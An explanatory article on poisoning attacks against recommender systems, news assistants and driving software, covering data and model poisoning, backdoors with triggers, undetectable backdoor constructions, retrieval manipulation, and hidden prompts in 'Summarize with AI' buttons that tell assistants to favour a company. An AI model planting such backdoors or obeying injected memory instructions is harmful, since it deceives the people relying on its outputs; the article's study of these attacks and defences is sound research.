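# How poisoned training data and models affect recommendations, news and automated driving

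## What poisoning is and how its effects reach people

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model, either through the data it learns from or through its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known attack to 2006, when computer-security researchers fed false network traffic to a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms and so misled it. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Any model that a company trains on material outsiders can supply has the same weakness. Such models now include the recommender systems that pick products and videos for people, the feeds and AI assistants through which people follow the news, and the software of automated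 vehicles.

### The three systems

A recommender system starts from a record of who clicked, liked, rated or bought what. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that use this record to learn a compact set of numbers for each user and each item. The system scores an item for a user by comparing their numbers, then shows each user the items with the highest scores. Every user's behaviour adjusts the same set of numbers, so strangers' clicks affect what each shopper sees. If many accounts that bought a popular kettle also bought a certain toaster, the toaster's score rises for other kettle owners. Learning from other people's purchases makes the recommendations useful, but a purchase record looks much the same whether it came from a customer or from someone posing as one, so fake accounts can influence recommendations too.

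News feeds work similarly but under more time pressure. Each time a person visits, the platform gathers candidate posts and a model estimates how likely the person is to open, share or comment on each one. A formula combines these estimates into a score that determines the order of the posts. An hour-old story has few clicks, so its score depends heavily on the wording of the headline, the outlet and the earliest reactions.

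Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. They then train it on a smaller set of good answers that people wrote, and again on people's judgements of which answers are better. What the model learned about an event stays in its parameters until developers train it again. For questions about recent events, many assistants therefore also search the web and give the model the text of the pages they find along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

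An automated vehicle processes information in stages. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, such as a lane edge, a cyclist or a stop sign. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. Neural networks trained on labelled recordings handle most of perception, and developers increasingly use them for the later stages too. Some developers train a single network to plan a path directly from camera images. An error in perception can pass through the later stages and change how the vehicle brakes. It can also have no effect, for instance when the network misreads a sign in one video frame but reads it correctly in the next twenty, or when a stored map already contains the stop line.

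### Data poisoning and model-level poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The developer does the damage unknowingly, by running an ordinary training procedure. Wang and colleagues put this compactly for recommenders. Training looks for the parameters Θ* that make a measure of error, L, as small as possible on the dataset D. An attacker contributes a further dataset D_M, and the developer ends up solving

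Θ* = arg min L(D, D_M)

instead of the same problem on D alone. The attacker's task is to choose D_M so that the resulting Θ* serves the attacker's purpose. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data, or of the user accounts, that the attacker controls.

Model-level poisoning corrupts the model's parameters, or the updates that reach it during training, and need not touch the data. Writers draw the boundary between data and model poisoning in slightly different places. Vassilev and colleagues draw it by whether the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, draw it by who runs the training. Under their definition, an attacker who only supplies data commits data poisoning, while one who trains a model and hands it over commits model poisoning, even if the model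 was trained on doctored data. The distinction matters because an attacker who runs the training does not have to guess how the victim will do it. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker already knows the victim's training procedure, which makes those attacks look somewhat easier than they would be for a real outsider.

How corrupted material gets in depends on the system. Recommenders and feeds are the most open, since almost anyone can register. A fake profile is an account whose ratings, clicks or purchases someone invented to influence the recommender. A promotion attack uses fake profiles or other poisoned material to make a chosen item appear in more people's recommendations. Wang and colleagues name three limits on the attacker: ignorance of how the system works inside, the cost of accounts and activity, and the need to blend in with real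 users. Frequent retraining gives attackers further chances to poison a system after launch. Vassilev and colleagues describe campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, relying on Google to keep updating it with new mail.

Language models are most exposed to poisoning through scraped web pages. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who downloads one fetches the current pages from those addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what later downloaders receive. If the publisher of the list also supplies a cryptographic hash of each page (a short fingerprint that changes when the content does), downloaders can detect the change.

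Attackers can poison training data through outsourced labelling, without relying on the web. Workers outline pedestrians, vehicles and signs in recorded footage for driving systems, and write and grade answers for language models. A dishonest worker can enter wrong labels. An attacker can also poison data when every label is correct. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies samples that contain a harmful pattern, and someone else labels them correctly.

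Model-level poisoning has two main routes. The first is downloading the weights, or parameters, of a trained network. Few developers train a large network from scratch; they start from one that another organisation has released. Fendley and colleagues report that the four most popular models on Hugging Face, a public repository, account for more than 250 million downloads, so a corrupted model that popular could end up in many products. The second route is federated learning, in which users' devices train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, which combines them. This protects privacy, but the server cannot inspect the data behind an update, and an attacker who controls a device can send a false update.

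### Untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks

Attackers differ in what they want the corrupted model to do. An untargeted attack makes the model worse at everything. Wang and colleagues suppose that a competitor of the platform would typically be behind it. A targeted attack changes the output only for a few chosen items, questions or objects, which suits a seller who wants to promote one product. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, which may be a particular pattern, object or phrase. The examples below are invented to illustrate each type.

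| | Shopping recommender | News assistant | Driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Random fake ratings make every customer's suggestions less relevant | Masses of garbled text make answers about all events less accurate | Wrong labels make the camera network miss more objects of every kind |
| Targeted | One toaster enters the lists of people who would not otherwise see it | The assistant misreports one election and answers other questions normally | The network fails to recognise one model of delivery van |
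| Backdoor | Any product whose photograph contains a small mark gets a high score | A rare phrase in the question brings out a prepared false answer | A stop sign with a certain sticker reads as a speed-limit sign |

Untargeted attacks tend to be noticed because they lower the accuracy figures that developers routinely check. A backdoor barely changes those figures, but the attacker has to act twice, first to corrupt the training and then to put the trigger in front of the system. Vassilev and colleagues single out backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the moment of use. Fendley and colleagues describe an exception that matters for news, in which the attacker adds no trigger and instead picks inputs that occur naturally, such as every text that mentions a certain name. Ordinary users then set off the behaviour by asking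 about that person, and there is little difference between such a backdoor and a targeted attack.

### Evasion, retrieval manipulation and stored memory

People outside the field use "poisoning" for several kinds of manipulation that don't change the model. Whether an attack changes the model affects who can carry it out, how many people it reaches and what would undo it.

An evasion attack causes an uncorrupted model to make a mistake by manipulating its input at the moment of use. Stickers on a stop sign could be part of either an evasion attack or a backdoor attack. The attack is evasion if the stickers form a pattern designed to make an honestly trained network misread the sign, and a backdoor if someone had put stickered signs with false labels into the training data so that the network learned to misread them. Fendley and colleagues trace the first demonstration of poisoning in deep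 neural networks to a 2017 experiment of the second kind. The two attacks look the same from the roadside, but the difference matters to the developer because cleaning the training data does not remove a weakness to evasion.

In retrieval manipulation, someone plants text that an assistant looks up when it answers. SoylentNews' *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a repost of an article by BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain, describes a deliberately silly example. Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then repeated the claim. He targeted the search step, so no model had to be retrained. Marketers have built a business on this step, called generative engine optimisation (GEO). BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* explains that it works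 best on obscure subjects, because there are few other pages for the assistant to compare with a false one.

The press nonetheless uses the stronger word, "poisoning". Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, applies it to planted web content. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) opens with a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning and cites as a success a DuckDuckGo AI search summary stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such a summary can draw on pages fetched at that moment, so it does not by itself show that any model's training data changed. Specialists are not entirely consistent either. Vassilev and colleagues classify planted documents as "indirect prompt injection", their term for attacks through outside material that a model takes in at the moment of use, but they call one variety "knowledge base poisoning". The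 same web page can also mislead a search today and enter the training data of next year's model.

Some assistants also have a memory, which stores notes about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button sends the assistant a prewritten prompt that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries and named the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The count does not measure how often these attempts changed an assistant's later advice. Even a successful attempt alters only one person's notes, which that person can delete, whereas a poisoned model behaves in the same corrupted way for everyone who uses it.

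Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked, is only sometimes poisoning. A thousand fake likes may lift a post simply because the ranking formula counts likes, which is not poisoning. It becomes poisoning when the platform trains its model on those likes and the model then ranks other posts, or posts in other people's feeds, differently.

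### From corruption to harm

A poisoned model harms someone only after a series of separate things have gone the attacker's way. Five links make up the chain:

1. Entry: the attacker gets corrupted material into the training data, or a corrupted update or file into the model.
2. Change: the model that comes out of training behaves as the attacker intended.
3. Survival: the change lasts through data filtering, testing, further training and later updates.
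4. Exposure: people or vehicles meet the changed output in ordinary use.
5. Harm: somebody buys the worse product, believes the false report or gets hurt on the road, and would not have done so otherwise.

Technical accounts of poisoning usually stop before anyone uses the model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) follows an attack through data collection, the crafting of poisoned samples, the contamination of the model, and evaluation and deployment, ending with a vulnerable model in service. Each step between the poisoned data and its effect on people can fail independently. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter and review their datasets, so corrupting a commercial system takes far more than a misleading paragraph on Wikipedia. Even when poisoning does change a system's output, a shopper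 may scroll past the promoted toaster, and a reader may know that the report is false.

Researchers most often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces the output the attacker wanted. It measures only the change in the model, not the other steps in the chain. In a typical experiment, the researchers mix the poisoned samples into the training set themselves, so entry is guaranteed. They then train the model, test it on inputs they have chosen, including the trigger if there is one, and count the results. No customers, readers or passengers take part. Fendley and colleagues list persistence, stealth and performance on clean inputs as separate measures, and these relate to survival. None of the six measures in their framework covers exposure or harm.

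Attacks with the same published success rate can differ widely in how often they cause harm. The probability that one attempt ends in harm is the product of five probabilities, one for each link, each conditional on the links before it. If an attack has a success rate of 95% and each of the other four links holds with probability 0.9, harm would follow in about 62% of attempts. If each of those four links holds with probability 0.3, harm would follow in fewer than 1%.

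Driving researchers can trace more of the path from a model's error to its effect on people with a closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs steer a real or simulated vehicle and so change what its sensors record next. Such a test shows whether a misread sign leads to a missed stop, which a test on stored photographs cannot. For recommenders and news, the scale of an effect is often hard to judge, and a low rate can mislead as badly as a high one. A promotion attack that places an item in the lists of only 2% of users would look weak in a results table, but on a site with ten million customers it would show the item to 200,000 of them.

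## Theory: how much false data it takes and what testing cannot rule out

An attacker has to choose the false data before the model is trained on it. For example, someone who wants to promote a toaster invents ratings for a few fake profiles, and the shop trains its model on them along with everyone else's. The attacker can tell whether the ratings worked only from the new recommendation lists. Theorists write this as one optimisation problem inside another.

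### The attacker's problem

The inner problem is the shop's ordinary training, in the form that Wang and colleagues give it. The outer problem is the attacker's. For a promotion attack the two together read:

choose D_M to maximise h(t, Θ*), where Θ* = arg min L(D, D_M) and D_M holds at most m fake profiles

As before, training on the genuine records D and the false records D_M yields the parameters Θ* that minimize the error L. The target item is t, and the hit ratio h is the share of genuine users whose recommendation lists include t. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) also limits how many items each fake profile may rate besides t, since a profile that rates everything is easy to spot.

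Solving this exactly would mean retraining the recommender for every candidate set of false ratings, and a single profile that rates 10 of 1,000 items on a five-point scale can take more than 10³⁰ forms. Fang and colleagues therefore approximate the solution by building one fake profile at a time, treating ratings as continuous numbers until the end, and replacing the yes-or-no test of whether t appears in a recommendation list with a smooth penalty that shrinks as t moves up the ranking. They also use an influence function to find the genuine users whose ratings most affect t's predicted scores, and concentrate on those users.

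An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one record disappeared, without retraining. If r̂ is the predicted rating and E the number of ratings in the training data, then

change in r̂ ≈ (1/E) × ∇r̂ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

∇ℓ is the gradient of the record's own error and shows which way the record pulls the parameters. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the training error over all records, or how steeply that error rises as the parameters move away from their current values. ∇r̂ measures how much the predicted rating changes when the parameters change slightly. All three come from the model as already trained.

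The shortcut is a straight-line estimate, so it is good for a few records among many but poor when the records in question make up much of the evidence about an item. Suppose a product has fifty ratings of 5 and fifty of 1, so its average is 3. Deleting one 5 changes the average by −0.0202, and the formula estimates −0.02. Deleting all fifty 5s lowers the average by 2, but the formula's estimates add up to a drop of only 1. Obscure products often have so little genuine data that a few fake ratings make up much of the total.

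### Why obscure items are cheap to promote

Some recommenders are simple enough to work out by hand how much false data an attack needs. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes one type that looks for pairs of items that the same users like. In an invented example, a shop's page for item A lists the five items that people most often viewed along with A. The fifth item has 120 joint views with A, and the attacker's item, T, has 15. If the shop ranks by the raw count, T needs 121 joint views to take fifth place, so the attacker must add 106.

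A raw count fills every list with bestsellers, so the shop may prefer to correct for popularity:

score = joint views ÷ √(total views of A × total views of the other item)

Suppose A has 10,000 total views, the fifth item has 4,000 and T has 100, and the same item is fifth under both rankings. The fifth item scores about 0.0190 and T scores 0.0150. Each false joint view adds one to the joint count and to the totals of A and T. After four false joint views, T scores 0.0186, still just below the fifth item. After five, it scores 0.0195 and enters the list.

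With the correction, the attack takes about one-twentieth as many false views because T is unpopular. If T had started with 4,000 views like its rival, the corrected ranking would have required 107 false views, about the same as the raw count. The correction helps customers find niche products, but it also gives a small number of false views a large effect. The shop could refuse to list any item with fewer than 50 joint views, which would raise the number of false views needed from 5 to 35 but would also exclude legitimate new items.

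The poisoning rate can also be a misleading measure of effort. In the example, the five false views are 0.05% of the traffic on A's page but a quarter of T's joint views with A.

### False data and false gradients

In federated learning, devices can send updates in the form of gradients, which are lists of numbers that give the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the error on a user's data. Someone who controls a device can send any list, but someone who only supplies false data is limited to gradients that some dataset would produce, because the device's unaltered software computes them. Critics had therefore called the threat of arbitrary gradients unrealistic, at least where the machines are trustworthy. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, someone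 who only supplies false data can do just as much damage.

An attacker can turn false data into false gradients just by computing them. Turning false gradients into false data is harder. Farhadkhani and colleagues study a setting in which every user has a personal model and a penalty pulls it towards a shared one. They show that if an attacker's false gradients settle to a fixed value and bring the shared model to the attacker's target, then some fixed personal model, reported in every round, would have nearly the same effect. The attacker then invents a dataset by labelling many random inputs with that model's answers. With enough such records, honest training reproduces the personal model, and the shared model ends up as close to the target as the attacker likes.

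The proof assumes that the training error is convex, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The learning rate must be constant and the false gradients must converge. The learning system must also let any user who supplies enough consistent data recover the model that the data came from, whatever other users do. Linear and logistic regression meet this last condition, but deep networks generally don't, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour, so there is no unique model to recover. The theory does cover an attacker who influences only the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed, provided the attacker can construct inputs with the required internal representation. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) summarises the result as a way to convert any model-poisoning attack into data poisoning, which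 is a broader claim than the theorem supports.

The theorem proves that a suitable dataset exists but does not limit its size. In linear regression a single record is enough, but its values grow with the number of users, and a basic check for outliers could flag it. If the attacker uses normal-sized records to get the same effect, the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. Farhadkhani and colleagues also tried the method on handwritten digits, where 2,000 false records were enough to make the shared model misidentify the digits despite 60,000 genuine ones. Those false images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an equally effective attack with normal pixel values took many more records.

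The attack worked against a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between personal and shared models, which gives an extreme personal model unlimited influence on the shared one. When the researchers used the unsquared distance instead, which caps each user's influence, their gradient attack failed.

### Can anyone secure a large model?

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that nobody can make a large model both highly accurate and secure if it learns from unvetted users. They say high accuracy requires data from such users. English Wikipedia has around 4 billion words, while a billion people writing a page a day would produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade, and social media conversations made up half the training data of Google's PaLM language model. Large models also seem to perform best when they memorise their training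 data. Honest users disagree, so a model cannot treat every unusual contribution as an attack.

Training repeatedly averages what different users' data contribute, so a general method for secure training would have to include a secure way to average. Suppose 1,000 users each report a number between −1 and 1, and one of them is malicious. The server receives 999 reports of −1 and one of +1. If the attacker sent the +1, the average of the honest reports is −1. If an honest user sent it and the attacker sent one of the −1s, the honest average is about −0.998. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any estimate it makes of the honest average is wrong by at least 0.001 in one of them.

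In general, if f of N users are malicious and contributions have size up to Δ, no method can guarantee an error below Δ × f/(N − f). El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters. If so, no method could guarantee a squared error below 10⁶ for a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand.

One objection is that people who post text cannot submit arbitrary lists of numbers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer it with the equivalence theorem, but the theorem's proof requires convex training errors, so their answer extends to deep language models only by analogy.

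They acknowledge one large exception. Several earlier proofs show that learning can resist poisoning when honest users are in the majority and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. They consider these conditions unrealistic for language and recommendations, but they note that different people usually give the same image the same label. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a news feed than to a network that recognises stop signs.

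The figure of 10⁶ is also smaller than it looks, because spreading it evenly over a trillion parameters shifts each one by 0.001, while typical contributions have a size of about 1. An attacker could instead move a million chosen parameters by a whole unit each, but only if honest users differ widely enough in those parameters to hide the change. Either way, the bound measures the distance between sets of parameters and doesn't show whether a reader would get a different answer about an election.

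The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that no guarantee can hold for every possible set of users, but a developer with particular data may be much safer than the worst case. Developers can lower f by verifying accounts or favouring trusted publishers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would reply that this shrinks the data and reduces accuracy, but that describes a trade-off, which is a considerably weaker claim than the "impossible" in their title. How much accuracy developers would lose in practice remains an empirical question.

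### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited amount of false data, however cleverly chosen, cannot change more than a stated part of the output. For classifiers, developers can train many models on random subsets of the data and use the majority vote of their predictions. If few records are false, most subsets contain none of them, so the false records cannot overturn a clear majority.

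*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapted this to recommenders. It draws a random sample of users, builds a small recommender from their ratings alone, and repeats this many times. Each customer then gets the N items with the most votes from these small recommenders. PORE guarantees that, with at most e fake users, at least r of the N items the customer would have seen without the attack stay on the list. This holds whatever ratings the fake users give, even if the attacker knows every genuine rating and the whole algorithm.

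There is no single limit on e, because r differs from customer to customer and shrinks as fake users are added, but the theorem does imply a ceiling for any given setting. One of the test datasets holds film ratings from 943 people, and by default Jia and colleagues drew samples of 200, with one vote per sample and ten films per list. If ten fake users join, only about 9.5% of the samples that include a given customer are free of them. To push every original film off the list, the attacker must divide the other 90.5% of the votes among ten replacements, which gives each about 9.1%. A film that every clean sample voted for would just stay on the list, but an eleventh fake user would be enough to push it off. This setting can therefore guarantee that at least one of the ten original films stays against at most ten fake users, or about 1% of accounts. For most customers the limit will be lower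 because clean samples disagree. Samples of 50 would raise the ceiling to about 45 fake users, but Jia and colleagues warn that small samples make the recommendations less accurate.

With no attack under way, PORE changed accuracy little. The researchers held back some of each person's ratings and measured what share of the ten recommended films were among them. For one standard algorithm, the share was 33.1% without PORE and 33.3% with it, and on a dataset of 6,040 people it fell from 27.0% to 26.3%. A second algorithm did slightly better with PORE on both datasets. However, these comparisons used larger samples than the default, with 300 people per sample in the smaller dataset, and at that size the ceiling falls from ten fake users to six. The more obvious drawback is the computation needed, since PORE trains 100,000 small recommenders by default.

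Calculating r requires a set of ratings known to be clean, which a shop already under attack may not have. PORE also certifies only against untargeted attacks. If nine of a customer's ten recommended items stay the same and the tenth becomes the attacker's toaster, the guarantee of r = 9 holds even though the promotion attack has succeeded. Jia and colleagues leave for future work the problem of guaranteeing a cap on how many customers see a promoted item.

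### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

Certificates of this kind also assume that whoever trains the model is honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm wants a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few details of the application. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can hide such a backdoor from every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

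One construction uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm gives an ordinary model an extra routine that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature and overrides the model's answer if it is. To use the backdoor, the firm writes a valid signature into minor details such as the last digits of the loan amount. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, so accuracy tests cannot detect the backdoor. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction does not hide the checking routine, however, so an inspector who reads the network's parameters might notice it.

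A stronger construction withstands even that inspection. It applies to a type of shallow network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them so that they contain a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Shifting an input along that direction flips the model's answer. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these numbers from untampered ones could also efficiently solve certain problems about high-dimensional lattices. Cryptographers believe no efficient solution exists, and they have built encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on that belief. The proof for another shallow network, which has a different activation function, relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data. The lattice-based backdoor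 has a practical weakness because anyone who sees an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference.

Most models in use are deeper, and developers adjust all their layers over many rounds of training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the stronger construction a proof of concept and leave open whether its hidden pattern would survive further training. They show that the signature backdoor can survive it, because any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that its gradient is zero for every measure of error and gradient descent changes nothing.

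The theorems also assume that the attacker controls the training or its random numbers. A seller with fake profiles or the owner of a scraped web page controls neither, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces that existing methods can find. Their result therefore concerns outsourced training and downloaded models. The proofs apply less directly to automated vehicles, because they let the attacker set the input's numbers directly, whereas a sticker on a sign reaches the network through a lens, in changing light and from a changing distance.

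A buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. The buyer can supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed procedure, but this does not help if the buyer relies on the firm to design the procedure. The buyer can also add random noise to each input several times and average the answers, which smooths away the effect of small alterations. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the alterations can be, because a firm that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger alteration.

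## Offline experiments on recommender systems

Most evidence about promotion attacks comes from recommenders that researchers train on their own computers. The researchers train a recommender on a public record of what people rated, bought or played, then add fake profiles and train it again. They then count how many genuine users' recommendation lists include the target item. No customer sees these lists, so researchers can repeat the experiment without deceiving anyone. One common dataset, MovieLens-1M, contains a million ratings of about 4,000 films by some 6,000 people.

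### Counting hits

The usual measure is the hit ratio from the previous section, written with the list length, so HR@20 is the hit ratio for lists of 20 items. Suppose a film site has 1,000 genuine users, and the target film appears in 5 of their 20-item lists before the attack and 17 afterwards. HR@20 rises from 0.5% to 1.7%, which a paper can report as a gain of 1.2 percentage points or of 240%. Some of that gain may be due to chance. Training starts from random numbers, so two recommenders trained on the same clean data produce slightly different lists.

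Researchers have adapted this design to several kinds of attack. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to promote an item with a few accounts. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who do not know what type of recommender they face. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) promotes an item only to users who have just looked at another specific item. *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses federated learning to reach a chosen subgroup.

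| | Data | Recommenders attacked | What the attacker knows | Poisoning rate | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Amazon books and art supplies, Steam games, MovieLens-1M | One matrix-factorisation model, two neural networks | Half of the users' records | 0.05% and 0.1% | Target in the top 20 of a user in a chosen group |
| Xie and colleagues | MovieLens-1M, Gowalla location check-ins, Amazon books | Two classic models, three graph networks | All genuine records | 1% | Any of five targets in a user's top 20 |
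| Zhang and colleagues | Amazon industrial and office products, MicroLens short videos | A generative recommender built on a small language model | The catalogue, and the recommender's answers to queries | 0.5% and 1% | Target in the list of a user whose latest item is the trigger |
| Yan and colleagues | Two MovieLens sets, Steam games | A federated neural network | The shared parameters | 0.1% and 0.2% of devices | Target in the top 5 or 10 of a user who does not already have it |

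Because of the differences in the last column, a hit ratio of 1% in one study can represent more exposure than 30% in another.

### From hand-made profiles to optimised ones

The oldest attacks fill in fake profiles by a simple rule. In a random attack, each fake user gives the target item the top rating and rates some other items chosen at random. An average attack gives those other items their average ratings, so the profile resembles an ordinary customer's. A bandwagon attack adds bestsellers, which many genuine users have rated, so the recommender treats the fake user as similar to more of them. Mao and colleagues credit Lam with the first systematic tests of random and average profiles and Mobasher with the bandwagon attack. Later researchers chose the profiles' contents by optimisation, as Fang and colleagues do, or trained one neural network to generate fake profiles alongside another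 that learned to tell them from real ones.

Hand-made fake profiles have very little effect on current recommenders. Xie and colleagues compared old and new attacks by adding 60 fake users to the 6,014 genuine ones in their version of MovieLens-1M. For WRMF, a standard recommender that learns a set of numbers for each user and each item, the hit ratio (the share of genuine users who were recommended a target film) was 6.14% without an attack. It was 6.20% after random profiles were added and 6.30% after profiles that mixed popular and random films. Repeated runs varied by about half a percentage point, so neither result can be distinguished from no attack. The best of the existing optimised attacks reached 7.71%, or about 94 more users than without an attack.

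### How few accounts are enough

According to Mao and colleagues, earlier attacks typically had a noticeable effect only when fake users numbered more than 1% of the user base. On a site with a million users, that means more than 10,000 fake accounts, and sceptics have doubted that anyone would create so many. The IndirectAD attack is designed to work with a tenth or a twentieth as many.

The attack promotes the target through a second item. Suppose the target is a book that few people in the intended audience would choose. The attacker finds another book that the audience would accept more readily and puts both in the fake profiles. The recommender learns that the two books go together, so promoting the second book also promotes the target. To pick the second book, the attacker trains a stand-in recommender on the available records, tries one small step of promotion on each candidate and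 chooses the one that responds best. Mao and colleagues call this second item a "trigger item", although, unlike a backdoor trigger, it does not have to be presented to the finished system.

Among users with similar tastes in the Amazon books data, ten fake users raised WRMF's hit ratio from zero to 1.14%, and five raised it to 0.38%. An earlier fake-profile attack with the same number of accounts left it at zero. For randomly chosen users, the newer attack reached 0.40% with ten fake accounts. The published percentages for the similar group are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the researchers checked 1,050 lists and found the target in 12 of them when there were ten fake users.

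Chance matters a lot with numbers this small. On MovieLens-1M, a rate of 0.05% means one fake user. Adding that user appeared to raise WRMF's hit ratio from 5.82% to 6.20%, but the two clean runs of WRMF in the same table differed by more, scoring 5.36% and 5.82%. The comparison with the earlier attack is not very stable either. Mao and colleagues later retested both attacks on randomly chosen book buyers, using ten fake accounts, and this time the earlier attack reached 0.31% and IndirectAD 0.74%. IndirectAD still did better, so the second item probably helps, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. With five accounts, the gap was no larger than the variation between runs.

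A higher poisoning rate does not guarantee a large audience. Xie and colleagues also used Amazon book records from 52,643 users, where a 1% poisoning rate means 526 fake accounts. Their strongest attack raised WRMF's hit ratio from 0.16% to 0.21%, so about 26 more people saw at least one of five target books. The attack used about 20 fake accounts for each extra person, and an ordinary advertisement might well be cheaper. On MovieLens-1M, 60 fake accounts reached up to 117 more people through the same model. The film set has 3,232 items and the book set 91,599, so far more books compete for each place in a list.

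### When the attacker does not know the model

Attackers need a recommender to optimise fake profiles against, but companies rarely disclose theirs. Attackers therefore usually train a stand-in and hope that profiles that work on it will also work on the real system. Xie and colleagues found that the effect only partly transfers. One established attack, designed with WRMF as the stand-in, raised the hit ratio for lists of ten by 32% when the target system also used WRMF, but by only 16% to 22% when it used one of three other models.

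Their remedy is to optimise against a slightly wrong version of the stand-in. At each step they train the stand-in on the genuine and fake records, then shift its parameters a short distance in the direction that hurts the attack most, and improve the fake records against this shifted model. In the notation of the previous section, with A for a measure of the attack's failure, the problem becomes:

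choose D_M to minimise the largest value of A(Θ* + δ) over all shifts δ of size at most ε

Profiles that still work after the worst small shift should depend less on the peculiarities of one model. Xie and colleagues support this with a bound. If the real recommender's parameters Θ_v lie within ε of the stand-in's, then

A(Θ_v) ≤ A(Θ*) + ε‖∇A(Θ*)‖ + Kε²/2

where K limits how quickly the gradient of A changes. An ordinary attack makes only the first term small, while the new method also reduces the second.

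The assumption about distance is hard to accept. Rotating all the user and item vectors of a factorisation model together would change nearly every parameter but none of the recommendations. Two models can therefore produce identical lists even when their parameters are far apart. The experiments are better evidence for the method. Xie and colleagues added it to five existing attacks and tried each on five recommenders and three datasets, and the average hit ratio rose in every combination. The improvement was often larger on unfamiliar models. For the attack just mentioned, the hit ratio for lists of 20 rose from 7.43% to 7.83% on WRMF itself. On BPR, a model trained to rank pairs of items, it rose from 3.33% to 4.34%, compared with 2.94% without any attack.

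In their results on WRMF, the hit ratio for popular films rose from 8.7% to at most 14.3%, and for unpopular films only from 0.26% to 0.62%. In relative terms the unpopular films gained more, with a 2.4-fold increase against 1.6-fold for the popular ones. An obscure item was easy to promote in the previous section's calculation, but that calculation concerned the list on a single item's page and a score that corrected for popularity. The models here rank the whole catalogue for each user, and a film with few ratings tends to be far from most users' tastes.

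### Attacks aimed at some users

A seller may care only about customers who are likely to buy. Zhang and colleagues show how to reach them in a newer type of recommender that works like a language model. The system gives each item a short code, reads the codes of the user's recent items in order, and generates the next item's code piece by piece. Zhang and colleagues cite a version in use on large short-video platforms.

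In these experiments, the attacker adds fake histories in which a popular item comes just before the target. The recommender learns the sequence and offers the target to anyone whose latest item is the popular one. This is a backdoor that ordinary customers trigger by shopping. In one test, a user had looked at cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper, which was the trigger. The target, a metal hose clamp, was not in the clean recommender's top 50, but it ranked first after poisoning at a rate of 0.5%.

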